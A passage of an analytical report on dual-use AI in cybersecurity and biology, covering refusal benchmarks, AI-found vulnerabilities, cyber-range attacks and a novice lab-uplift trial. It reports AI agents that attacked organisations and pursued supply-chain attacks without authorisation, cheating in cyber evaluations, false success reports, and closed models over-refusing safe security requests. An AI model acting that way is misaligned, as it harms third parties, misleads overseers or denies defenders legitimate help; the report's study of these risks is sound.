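Even genuine success on a test may not carry over to real use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that performance on one task can be a poor guide to performance on a similar-looking one, and that dangerous abilities suggested by cheap benchmarks may not appear under more realistic conditions. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, also says that benchmarks can't capture the complexities of the real world. It describes quantitative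 risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research, which could reduce the need for large safety margins.

Anyone who sets a capability threshold has to choose a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous models through but delays more harmless ones.

### Measuring benefit and danger together

Weighing added harm against lost benefits requires a common unit, which testers rarely have. Tests of weapons knowledge and medical diagnosis both produce percentages, but a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on both. CSIS says a test of dangerous abilities should also measure possible help to defenders, but doesn't explain how to weigh it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that a developer may tolerate more risk when expected benefits rise, but doesn't say how much more.

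Some researchers have begun to record benefit and risk together. Scale AI used DualChem to compare models' behaviour with the benefit and risk of each question. Its researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models mostly answered even when they identified a question as dual-use. These are the company's own results, and they cover how models responded, not how much the answers helped chemists or criminals.

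*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested protections for biology assistants that were supposed to interfere with at most 20% of harmless requests. On 104 new pairs of requests, the protections interfered with risky requests more often than harmless ones, but they exceeded the 20% limit. Mahato concludes that the evidence does not show a reduction in biological risk. The higher rate for risky requests is encouraging, but refusals are only an indirect measure of whether attacks would fail.

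### CyberDualEval

CyberDualEval, which Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure benefit and danger together. It builds three tasks from each of 430 software flaws, most of them already public. In the analysis task, the model has to find and explain a flaw in the code. In the second task, it receives a description of the flaw and has to write a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. In the third, it has to write an exploit that does damage, for instance by taking over the machine. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the analysis explains an error-handling mistake, the proof of concept crashes PHP, and the exploit lets an outsider run commands on the server.

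Saebo and colleagues count every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify because some barely help an attacker and others are almost ready to use in an attack. Three security experts therefore gave each one a Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how close a correct answer would bring an attacker to unauthorised access or damage.

| Score | What a correct proof of concept provides | Number of flaws | Treated as |
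|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists, such as a crash | 99 | Safe |
| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls | 58 | Safe |
| 3 | A strong, reusable means of attack | 80 | Risky |
| 4 | The harmful result itself, or nearly | 193 | Risky |

To check the scores, Saebo and colleagues ran what was in effect an uplift trial with AI models as the attackers. They asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. At score 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27. At score 3, DeepSeek's successes rose only from 14 to 17 out of 24, while MiMo's rose from 11 to 18. The higher-scoring proofs of concept do help, but DeepSeek wrote more than half of these exploits without one, so refusing to write the proof of concept would not have stopped an attacker who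 had downloaded DeepSeek.

In the main test, ten models attempted all 1,290 tasks. Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 proofs of concept that Saebo and colleagues consider safe. Some models also refused many analyses. Overall, each of the five refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests. Claude Opus 4.8 did even worse at telling safer proofs of concept from riskier ones, refusing 93% of the safer ones but only 76% of the riskier ones.

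The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. On the tasks that Saebo and colleagues could check, the models succeeded at 62–68% of safe requests and 59–64% of risky ones. One would expect a gap this small from a dual-use capability that nothing restrains. Refusals can also hinder defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face found that frontier models would not help with critical parts of its defence, and it switched to open-weight models.

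Saebo and colleagues summarise each model's choices as "refusal quality", the share of safe requests it accepts plus the share of risky requests it refuses, minus one. A model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0, and one with perfect judgement scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.724. However, a rule that accepted every analysis and refused everything else, regardless of danger, would score 0.733. The best result therefore reflects a sensible blanket policy and little ability to judge individual cases.

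The five strictest closed models had no successes on risky tasks, but this result measures the companies' services, not the models alone. Across the closed models, 99.5% of refusals came from the provider's filters or a switch to a weaker model rather than from the model itself. Those filters don't protect stolen weights, so the result doesn't show how dangerous a theft would be. In 12 cases, the refusal came only after Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace.

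Each model attempted each task only once, so the results have no error bars, and small differences between models may be chance. Saebo and colleagues could automatically check success on 401 of the 1,290 tasks. They chose these because reliable checks were feasible, which left the most dangerous kind of flaw underrepresented. The experts gave exactly the same score in only about half of their pairwise comparisons, although they agreed in 82% of them on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky. Models may also have been trained on some of these public flaws and their published exploits, in which case the test would overstate their ability to exploit unpublished flaws.

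CyberDualEval measures both help and harm, but only as shares of requests, and its refusal quality metric gives the two shares equal weight. If a service received 1,000 requests, 990 of them safe, a model that refused 28% of the safe requests and all of the risky ones would turn away 277 safe requests to stop 10 risky ones. Those refusals would be worthwhile if even one of the 10 would have shut down a city's hospitals, but not if each would have led to a defaced website.

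## Finding software flaws to repair or exploit them

People have used AI for both defense and attack more in software security than in any other field. By late 2026, companies had patched thousands of flaws found by AI models, government testers had watched models take over simulated company networks, and criminals were using AI tools to attack real networks.

### From a flaw to a patch or an exploit

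Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw and confirm that it is real before they can repair or exploit it. Older models were better at finding flaws than at confirming them. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*, the model tested each suspected flaw by writing, compiling and running a small program to trigger it. Maintainers can quickly check a report that includes such a program, which matters because many now receive large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports.

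According to Cloudflare, other frontier models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview and could explain why a bug was interesting, but they usually stopped before establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview combined several minor flaws into one serious exploit. That makes it harder to decide what to fix, because security teams rank flaws by severity and leave the minor ones in a backlog, sometimes for years, and a low rating no longer justifies waiting if a model can combine them.

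Once a flaw is confirmed, the defender has to write a patch that breaks nothing else and get it onto every machine that runs the program, while the attacker needs an exploit that works reliably and one machine that still has the flaw. Models can write both patches and exploits, but much of the defender's remaining work is testing, scheduling and persuading other people to install the update.

OpenAI sought both exploits and patches when it tested GPT-6 Astra on an operating system. Within 12 hours, the model had discovered several unknown flaws and developed an exploit that gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI then requested reports and patches for the flaws and disclosed them. It is withholding the product's name while some systems may remain unpatched.

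### What defenders have found and fixed

The largest defensive effort so far is Project Glasswing, the restricted programme that gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, states that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the top two grades of severity, in their software in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. The model also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

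The partners counted their own bugs, and Anthropic, which sells the model, published the totals. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides better evidence, because six independent security firms checked most of the results that have been assessed.

| Flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All flaws that Mythos Preview reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that it rated serious | 6,202 |
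| Those that people had carefully assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Assessed flaws that were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Of the flaws assessed, 90.6% were real, but Mythos Preview had overestimated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. Anthropic projects that about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws will prove both real and serious. This projection assumes that the assessed flaws were typical of the rest. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the final number will be lower.

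Only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were patched. Anthropic gives three reasons: many reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers are overloaded. A few maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly, and it had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. If that average covers only bugs that had already been patched, it leaves out the slowest cases and is too low.

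In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) is suspicious of the data because of the low number of patches. He objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His complaint about secrecy is fair, although publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Cloudflare's experience partly supports his view of Mythos, because other models found many of the same bugs. But those models rarely turned the bugs into working exploits, and Cloudflare had no obvious reason to favor one supplier.

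The clearest comparison between two models comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its team used Opus 4.6 to find 22 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 148, then used an early version of Mythos Preview to find another 271 that it fixed in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the team had gained months of practice in between, although the later search began after Mozilla had removed the bugs that the earlier model found. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

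Mozilla shipped fixes for all 271 flaws, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of 530. Mozilla owns its code and pays people to repair it, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers who hear about the flaws from somebody else. Companies that used Claude Security, a product based on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. For defence, the owner's ability to fix flaws can matter more than the strength of the model. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it planned to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

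Governments have started similar work. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses frontier AI to search government code in a project called DROMOS, whose pilot uncovered hundreds of potential issues. Potential issues are unconfirmed, so this number isn't comparable with Mozilla's.

### How far models can attack by themselves

After finding a flaw, an intruder attacking a company still has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test this. The attack takes 32 steps, and the network's defences are weak. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos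 was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three successes to six may be partly luck. If the true success rate had been 45% both times, a gap at least that wide would appear about a quarter of the time. Because the chain is long, a small gain in reliability at each step can also greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and gets only one try at each. A 96.3% chance per step gives it about a 30% chance of finishing, and a 98.4% chance gives it about 60%.

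AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. It found that this length was doubling every few months, that the pace had increased, and that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend. For comparison, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on ordinary software tasks. At that rate, the length of task that models can complete grows about sevenfold in a year. Longer tasks aren't necessarily more harmful, though, and AISI describes its set of cyber tasks as narrow.

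By December, AISI had a much harder network, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It simulates a research company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were under about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%.

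Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had expected the test to remain useful for months. With no instructions beyond the objective, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

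Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and one of Windows' stronger protections was disabled for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

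Other features could make the result an underestimate. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might improve performance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. This is a reasonable reading of the test, but AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, so nobody can calculate from the test how many more crimes would succeed.

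A separate evaluation found clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security laboratory that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Socket notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These results are compatible with AISI's because the two organizations tested different systems and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Both found a large improvement from Sol to Astra.

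### Attacks on real organisations

The best-known case of misuse predates all these models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Its operators told the model that they were testing defences, the same explanation a legitimate security firm would give. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making the main decisions. The model's output also included false reports of success, so the operators had to check its results.

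That percentage measures AI's share of the labour, not the uplift it provided. A state-backed group could probably have attacked the same organisations without AI, only more slowly or with more staff. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns, although checking for false claims by the AI would reduce the gain. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that AI can make skilled attackers more productive, but weak evidence on whether it can enable novices to carry out similar attacks.

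Evidence about less specialised attackers came a year later, when the NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that criminals are using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model carry out an attack by itself. Security professionals originally designed such tools to test their clients' defences. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

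According to the NCSC, these attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness, and their AI agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker lacks. It still describes "an uplift in capability", because the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Both claims can be true if uplift means a better chance of success, since a faster and more thorough search is more likely to find a familiar kind of weakness. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

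The phrase "marked rise" gives no figure, and the NCSC's annual statistics end before the rise began. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: through a public-facing application, deceptive messages, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. Better code would help with some of these, but an intruder who has an employee's password can get in without exploiting a software flaw.

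A much larger case may have occurred in late November, when an attack that TRT Haber describes as AI-assisted hit Britain's benefits ministry. On the fifth day, millions of claimants still could not reach many online services. The government had not named anyone responsible by 1 December. The disruption shows how much harm a cyberattack can do, but it will be unclear how much AI added to that harm until investigators publish what it contributed.

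The NCSC thinks many of the recent attacks use cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. A halt to further growth would not remove the open models already released, so it would do little about these attacks, though it might affect later ones. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. Haigh now expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. AISI had been more cautious about whether open developers would reproduce the latest jumps. If Haigh is right, a halt that reached open-weight developers within a few months could keep those abilities out of general circulation, but a halt in 2028 would be too late.

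### Agents that attacked without a malicious user

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody had asked them to attack it. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It investigated an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, which had pursued a supply-chain attack, meaning an attempt to reach victims through software they rely on. In September, AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, though only in simulations.

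These incidents differ from GTG-1002 because there was no criminal to identify, so vetting users or delaying public release would not have prevented them. Better containment would help, and the incidents led to pauses at OpenAI as well as security changes at AISI. (AISI ran its December tests with no internet connection.)

The incidents make the case for limiting capability stronger than records of crime alone would. A more capable agent that ignores its instructions can presumably do more damage in the same time, and developers have to run it before they can learn how it behaves. But existing models caused the real incidents, so a halt at today's level would not end this danger either. It would mainly give developers time to improve containment before running more capable models.

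Unsanctioned behaviour can also distort test scores. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe give the leading argument that the balance between attackers and defenders can change direction as both sides invest more. They argue that some conflicts favour attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high, a pattern they call "offensive-then-defensive scaling". One of their examples is software vulnerabilities. When neither side searches much, extra effort is likely to show the attacker something the defender has missed. When both search very thoroughly, the defender finds nearly everything, leaving little or nothing to exploit.

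A small model makes the argument more precise. Suppose a program has N flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance p of finding any one of them. The defender patches a share f of the flaws it finds before anyone can exploit them. An attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender has not both found and patched it, so the expected number of usable flaws is

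N × p × (1 − f × p)

The table shows the result for 1,000 flaws. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the number of flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All found flaws patched in time | 80% patched in time | 50% patched in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 252 | 495 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 500 |

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, better searching for flaws helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If defenders patch in time every flaw they find, the shift comes when each side finds half the flaws. If they patch only 80% in time, the shift comes later, and the attacker still ends with more usable flaws than at the start. At 50% or below, it never comes, and every improvement in searching gives the attacker more usable flaws. Defenders have to patch in time about 91% of the flaws they find to leave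 the attacker with fewer usable flaws than at the start.

Glasswing's 14% was an early count and will have risen since, so it would be unfair to put it straight into the formula. But it counts flaws for which a maintainer had written a patch, and somebody still has to install that patch. Suppose a million machines need one, and half of those still vulnerable receive it each week. Attackers who take four weeks to write an exploit would find 62,500 vulnerable machines, while those who take one day would find about 906,000. In the tests that Axios described, Mythos Preview had already cut the time needed to write an exploit from weeks to hours. AI can therefore give attackers an advantage even when defenders know about every flaw.

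Installing patches faster would reverse that advantage. If half the machines still vulnerable were updated every day instead of every week, only about 1,000 would remain after ten days. Haigh therefore tells organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. But The Record reports that officials have asked for basic patching and monitoring for years and that industry still does them unevenly.

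Some equipment will never get a patch. ITPro notes that critical sectors such as energy use old systems that are hard to update and were never meant to be connected to the internet. For them, f is zero, and the number of usable flaws rises in proportion to the attacker's skill. The NCSC advises owners to replace such systems or take them offline. That works for an old office server, but disconnecting a power station's controls may be expensive, and an intruder who reaches the internal network may still find them.

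Defenders may be better placed than the table suggests, for two reasons. Attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so their searches are not independent. Cloudflare found that different models turned up many of the same bugs, which suggests considerable overlap. In the extreme case, if defenders found every flaw that attackers find and patched it promptly, attackers at any level of skill would have nothing left to exploit. Defenders can also use a model to check new code before they release it, so that users never have to install a repair for the flaws it catches.

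When one side has a stronger model, it can find flaws that the other side misses. Firefox still contained at least 271 unfixed flaws after its makers had searched it with Opus 4.6. Each new generation of models can expose flaws that the previous one missed, and defenders must then start patching again. This is a good argument for holding capability steady for a time. If both sides had the same models, defenders could work through the flaws those models can find, leaving attackers fewer to exploit each month. The argument fails if attackers can get a stronger model from outside the limit, because they could then exploit flaws that defenders could not find.

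Staged access offers some of the same advantage without stopping growth, but it helps less if patching takes longer than the head start it gives defenders. A one-month lead was evidently useful to Mozilla, but it would help an open-source project with one volunteer and 40 reports waiting much less.

Even very good patching might not reduce crime much. A commentary for the British defence institute RUSI argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to work where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment, or recruiting insiders. This is plausible because most successful attacks already rely on known weaknesses, poor passwords or deception. But attacks that depend on human work may cost more per victim, which would be a real gain for defenders.

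The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the near term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The evidence from 2026 fits his view better than Holley's. Models find flaws faster than most organisations can repair them, and attackers don't need anyone's approval before using a new tool. Holley may still prove right about browsers and other software whose makers can update it quickly, and perhaps eventually about much other software.

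Better data could settle how long the attackers' advantage will last. For each serious flaw, researchers would need to know when a defender found it, when a patch appeared, when attackers first used it, and what share of machines had installed the patch by then. An average installation time is not enough, because attackers look for the machines that are slowest to update. Researchers would also need to know how often attackers and defenders find the same flaw, so they could replace the assumption in the model above that the two groups find flaws independently.

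Losses matter more than any of these dates. Incident counts can rise because detection has improved, and enrolment in the NCSC's warning service grew by 52% in a year. Researchers would have to compare money lost, days of disrupted service and injuries between similar organisations that received AI security tools early and late. Governments could arrange this fairly easily by choosing at random which hospitals or local utilities get the tools first. If losses fell only at organisations that patch quickly, stronger models would be protecting well-run organisations while exposing everyone else, and funding patching would do more good than building another model that finds flaws.

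## Biology and chemistry for medicines and weapons

Two kinds of AI matter in biology and chemistry. General language models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, explain published research, plan experiments and suggest why one has failed. Specialised design models learn from molecular or genetic data instead of ordinary text and propose new molecules, proteins or even whole genomes. The main worries are that language models could let many more people attempt what specialists can already do, and that design models could let specialists make something worse than any existing weapon.

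People increasingly use general models and specialist design tools together. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins for other laboratories, describes systems in which a general model plans the work, runs specialist design tools and sends the results to an automated laboratory. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that language-model agents can now do some of this design work by themselves. This may give people access to specialist tools they could not have used otherwise, and it lets experts try far more designs.

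### Viruses, proteins and an enzyme system

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria, and doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In September 2025, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a paper from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, reported that two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, had designed complete genomes for working phages. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the researchers built nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 viable viruses. A mixture of the new phages cleared *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to the natural phage on which the designs were based, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do.

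This is good evidence because the researchers made the viruses and watched them kill bacteria, though they have not treated a patient with them. CAS adds that building and screening are now a bigger obstacle than computing, since the number of designs researchers have to build rises very fast as genomes get longer. Anyone designing a larger and more harmful virus would face the same obstacle.

General models have also had some success at running design tools. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do, with very little human involvement after an initial prompt. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked, with rates from 90% on the easiest target to zero on the hardest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that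 Anthropic considers 10–15% typical for the field, and that two outside firms made and tested the proteins. The outside testing makes the result more credible than most company claims, though researchers had already studied many of the targets extensively.

A protein that binds to its target is still far from being a medicine. Rentosertib, a drug for a usually fatal lung disease, has gone further. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. In a 71-patient trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety, and fewer than 20 patients took the highest dose, so the benefit still needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

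Anthropic made a more disputed claim on 23 September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers gave the first instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to pursue.

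Anthropic calls the system ART and does not yet know what it does. Early experiments suggest that scientists could program it as they program CRISPR, but nobody had reviewed the preprint when the company announced it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

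Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then questioned how much of the discovery was Claude's own. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Cumhuriyet's Turkish account, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, adds that the team had studied ART and related molecules for four years without yet publishing, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists could not see that input.

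Both accounts may be true, since two groups that study similar sequences can easily find the same thing. Outsiders can't check what Claude learned from. If it drew on the Copenhagen team's work, the 21-hour search is poor evidence of how fast agents can discover something unaided. Either way, the agents produced a promising lead, and people still have to find out what the system does and whether it is useful in medicine.

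### Design tools turned to harm

The best-known demonstration of misuse used drug-discovery software, not a language model. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with software that normally penalised molecules likely to be toxic. For a conference on weapons control, the researchers had it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical weapons and others that it predicted would be more poisonous.

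Nobody made any of the molecules, so the predictions remain untested. The experiment clearly showed that the software's ability to predict toxicity, which was used to keep patients safe, could also be used to find toxic molecules. It did not show that the software would be much help in making a chemical weapon, because a list of 40,000 new ones adds little for someone who can already make a known weapon and doesn't help someone who can't.

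Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order resembles a dangerous sequence. In a later study, a team led by Microsoft tested whether design tools could produce harmful proteins that this software would not recognise. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The team had generated more than 75,000, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers also repaired the weakness they found.

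*The Paraphrase Project* describes how the researchers then worked with four DNA companies on improved screening software. After the update, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The designs existed only on computers, so it is unclear how many of the missed 3% would have done any harm.

A 3% gap is less serious than it sounds if companies follow up on the orders they catch. If the chances are independent, a customer who placed two such orders would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting both past the software, and one alert could be enough to start an investigation. But that protection exists only where companies screen orders and share alerts. In November 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* article listed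 in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

The repair also depends on knowing which proteins are dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that companies screen for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which entirely new proteins might be harmful is still a significant challenge.

### The laboratory trial with novices

The strongest evidence on language models comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 153 people with very little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was not dangerous, and scientists use it to carry genes into cells.

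Researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked independently for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block risky requests.

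| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models did not improve completion of the core sequence, the main outcome. In cell culture, people with models did better and succeeded about six days earlier. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants, but met it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. A larger share of the model group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked.

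Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Far fewer did, so they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

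The researchers later combined all the tasks in one statistical model to get more out of the data. The model estimates that people with language models are 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of some benefit is about 86%. An analysis that researchers choose after seeing disappointing data deserves less trust than one they planned, but this result is plausible and fits the faster progress in cell culture. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reaches a similar conclusion, that there is probably no large effect but there are signs of a modest one.

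The trial was easier than an attack in some respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through all of them. But a determined attacker might use the models better than the participants, who had only four hours of training in using language models. Of those with access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how an expert's hands move.

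### Wrong advice or missing skill

Many people took the result as proof that novices fail because they lack practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going through participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right way to join them, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made practical work look like the main problem.

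However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and their success rate in the practical part was 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. Those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. But if good advice had let them succeed at the same rate as the others, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have finished, instead of 12.

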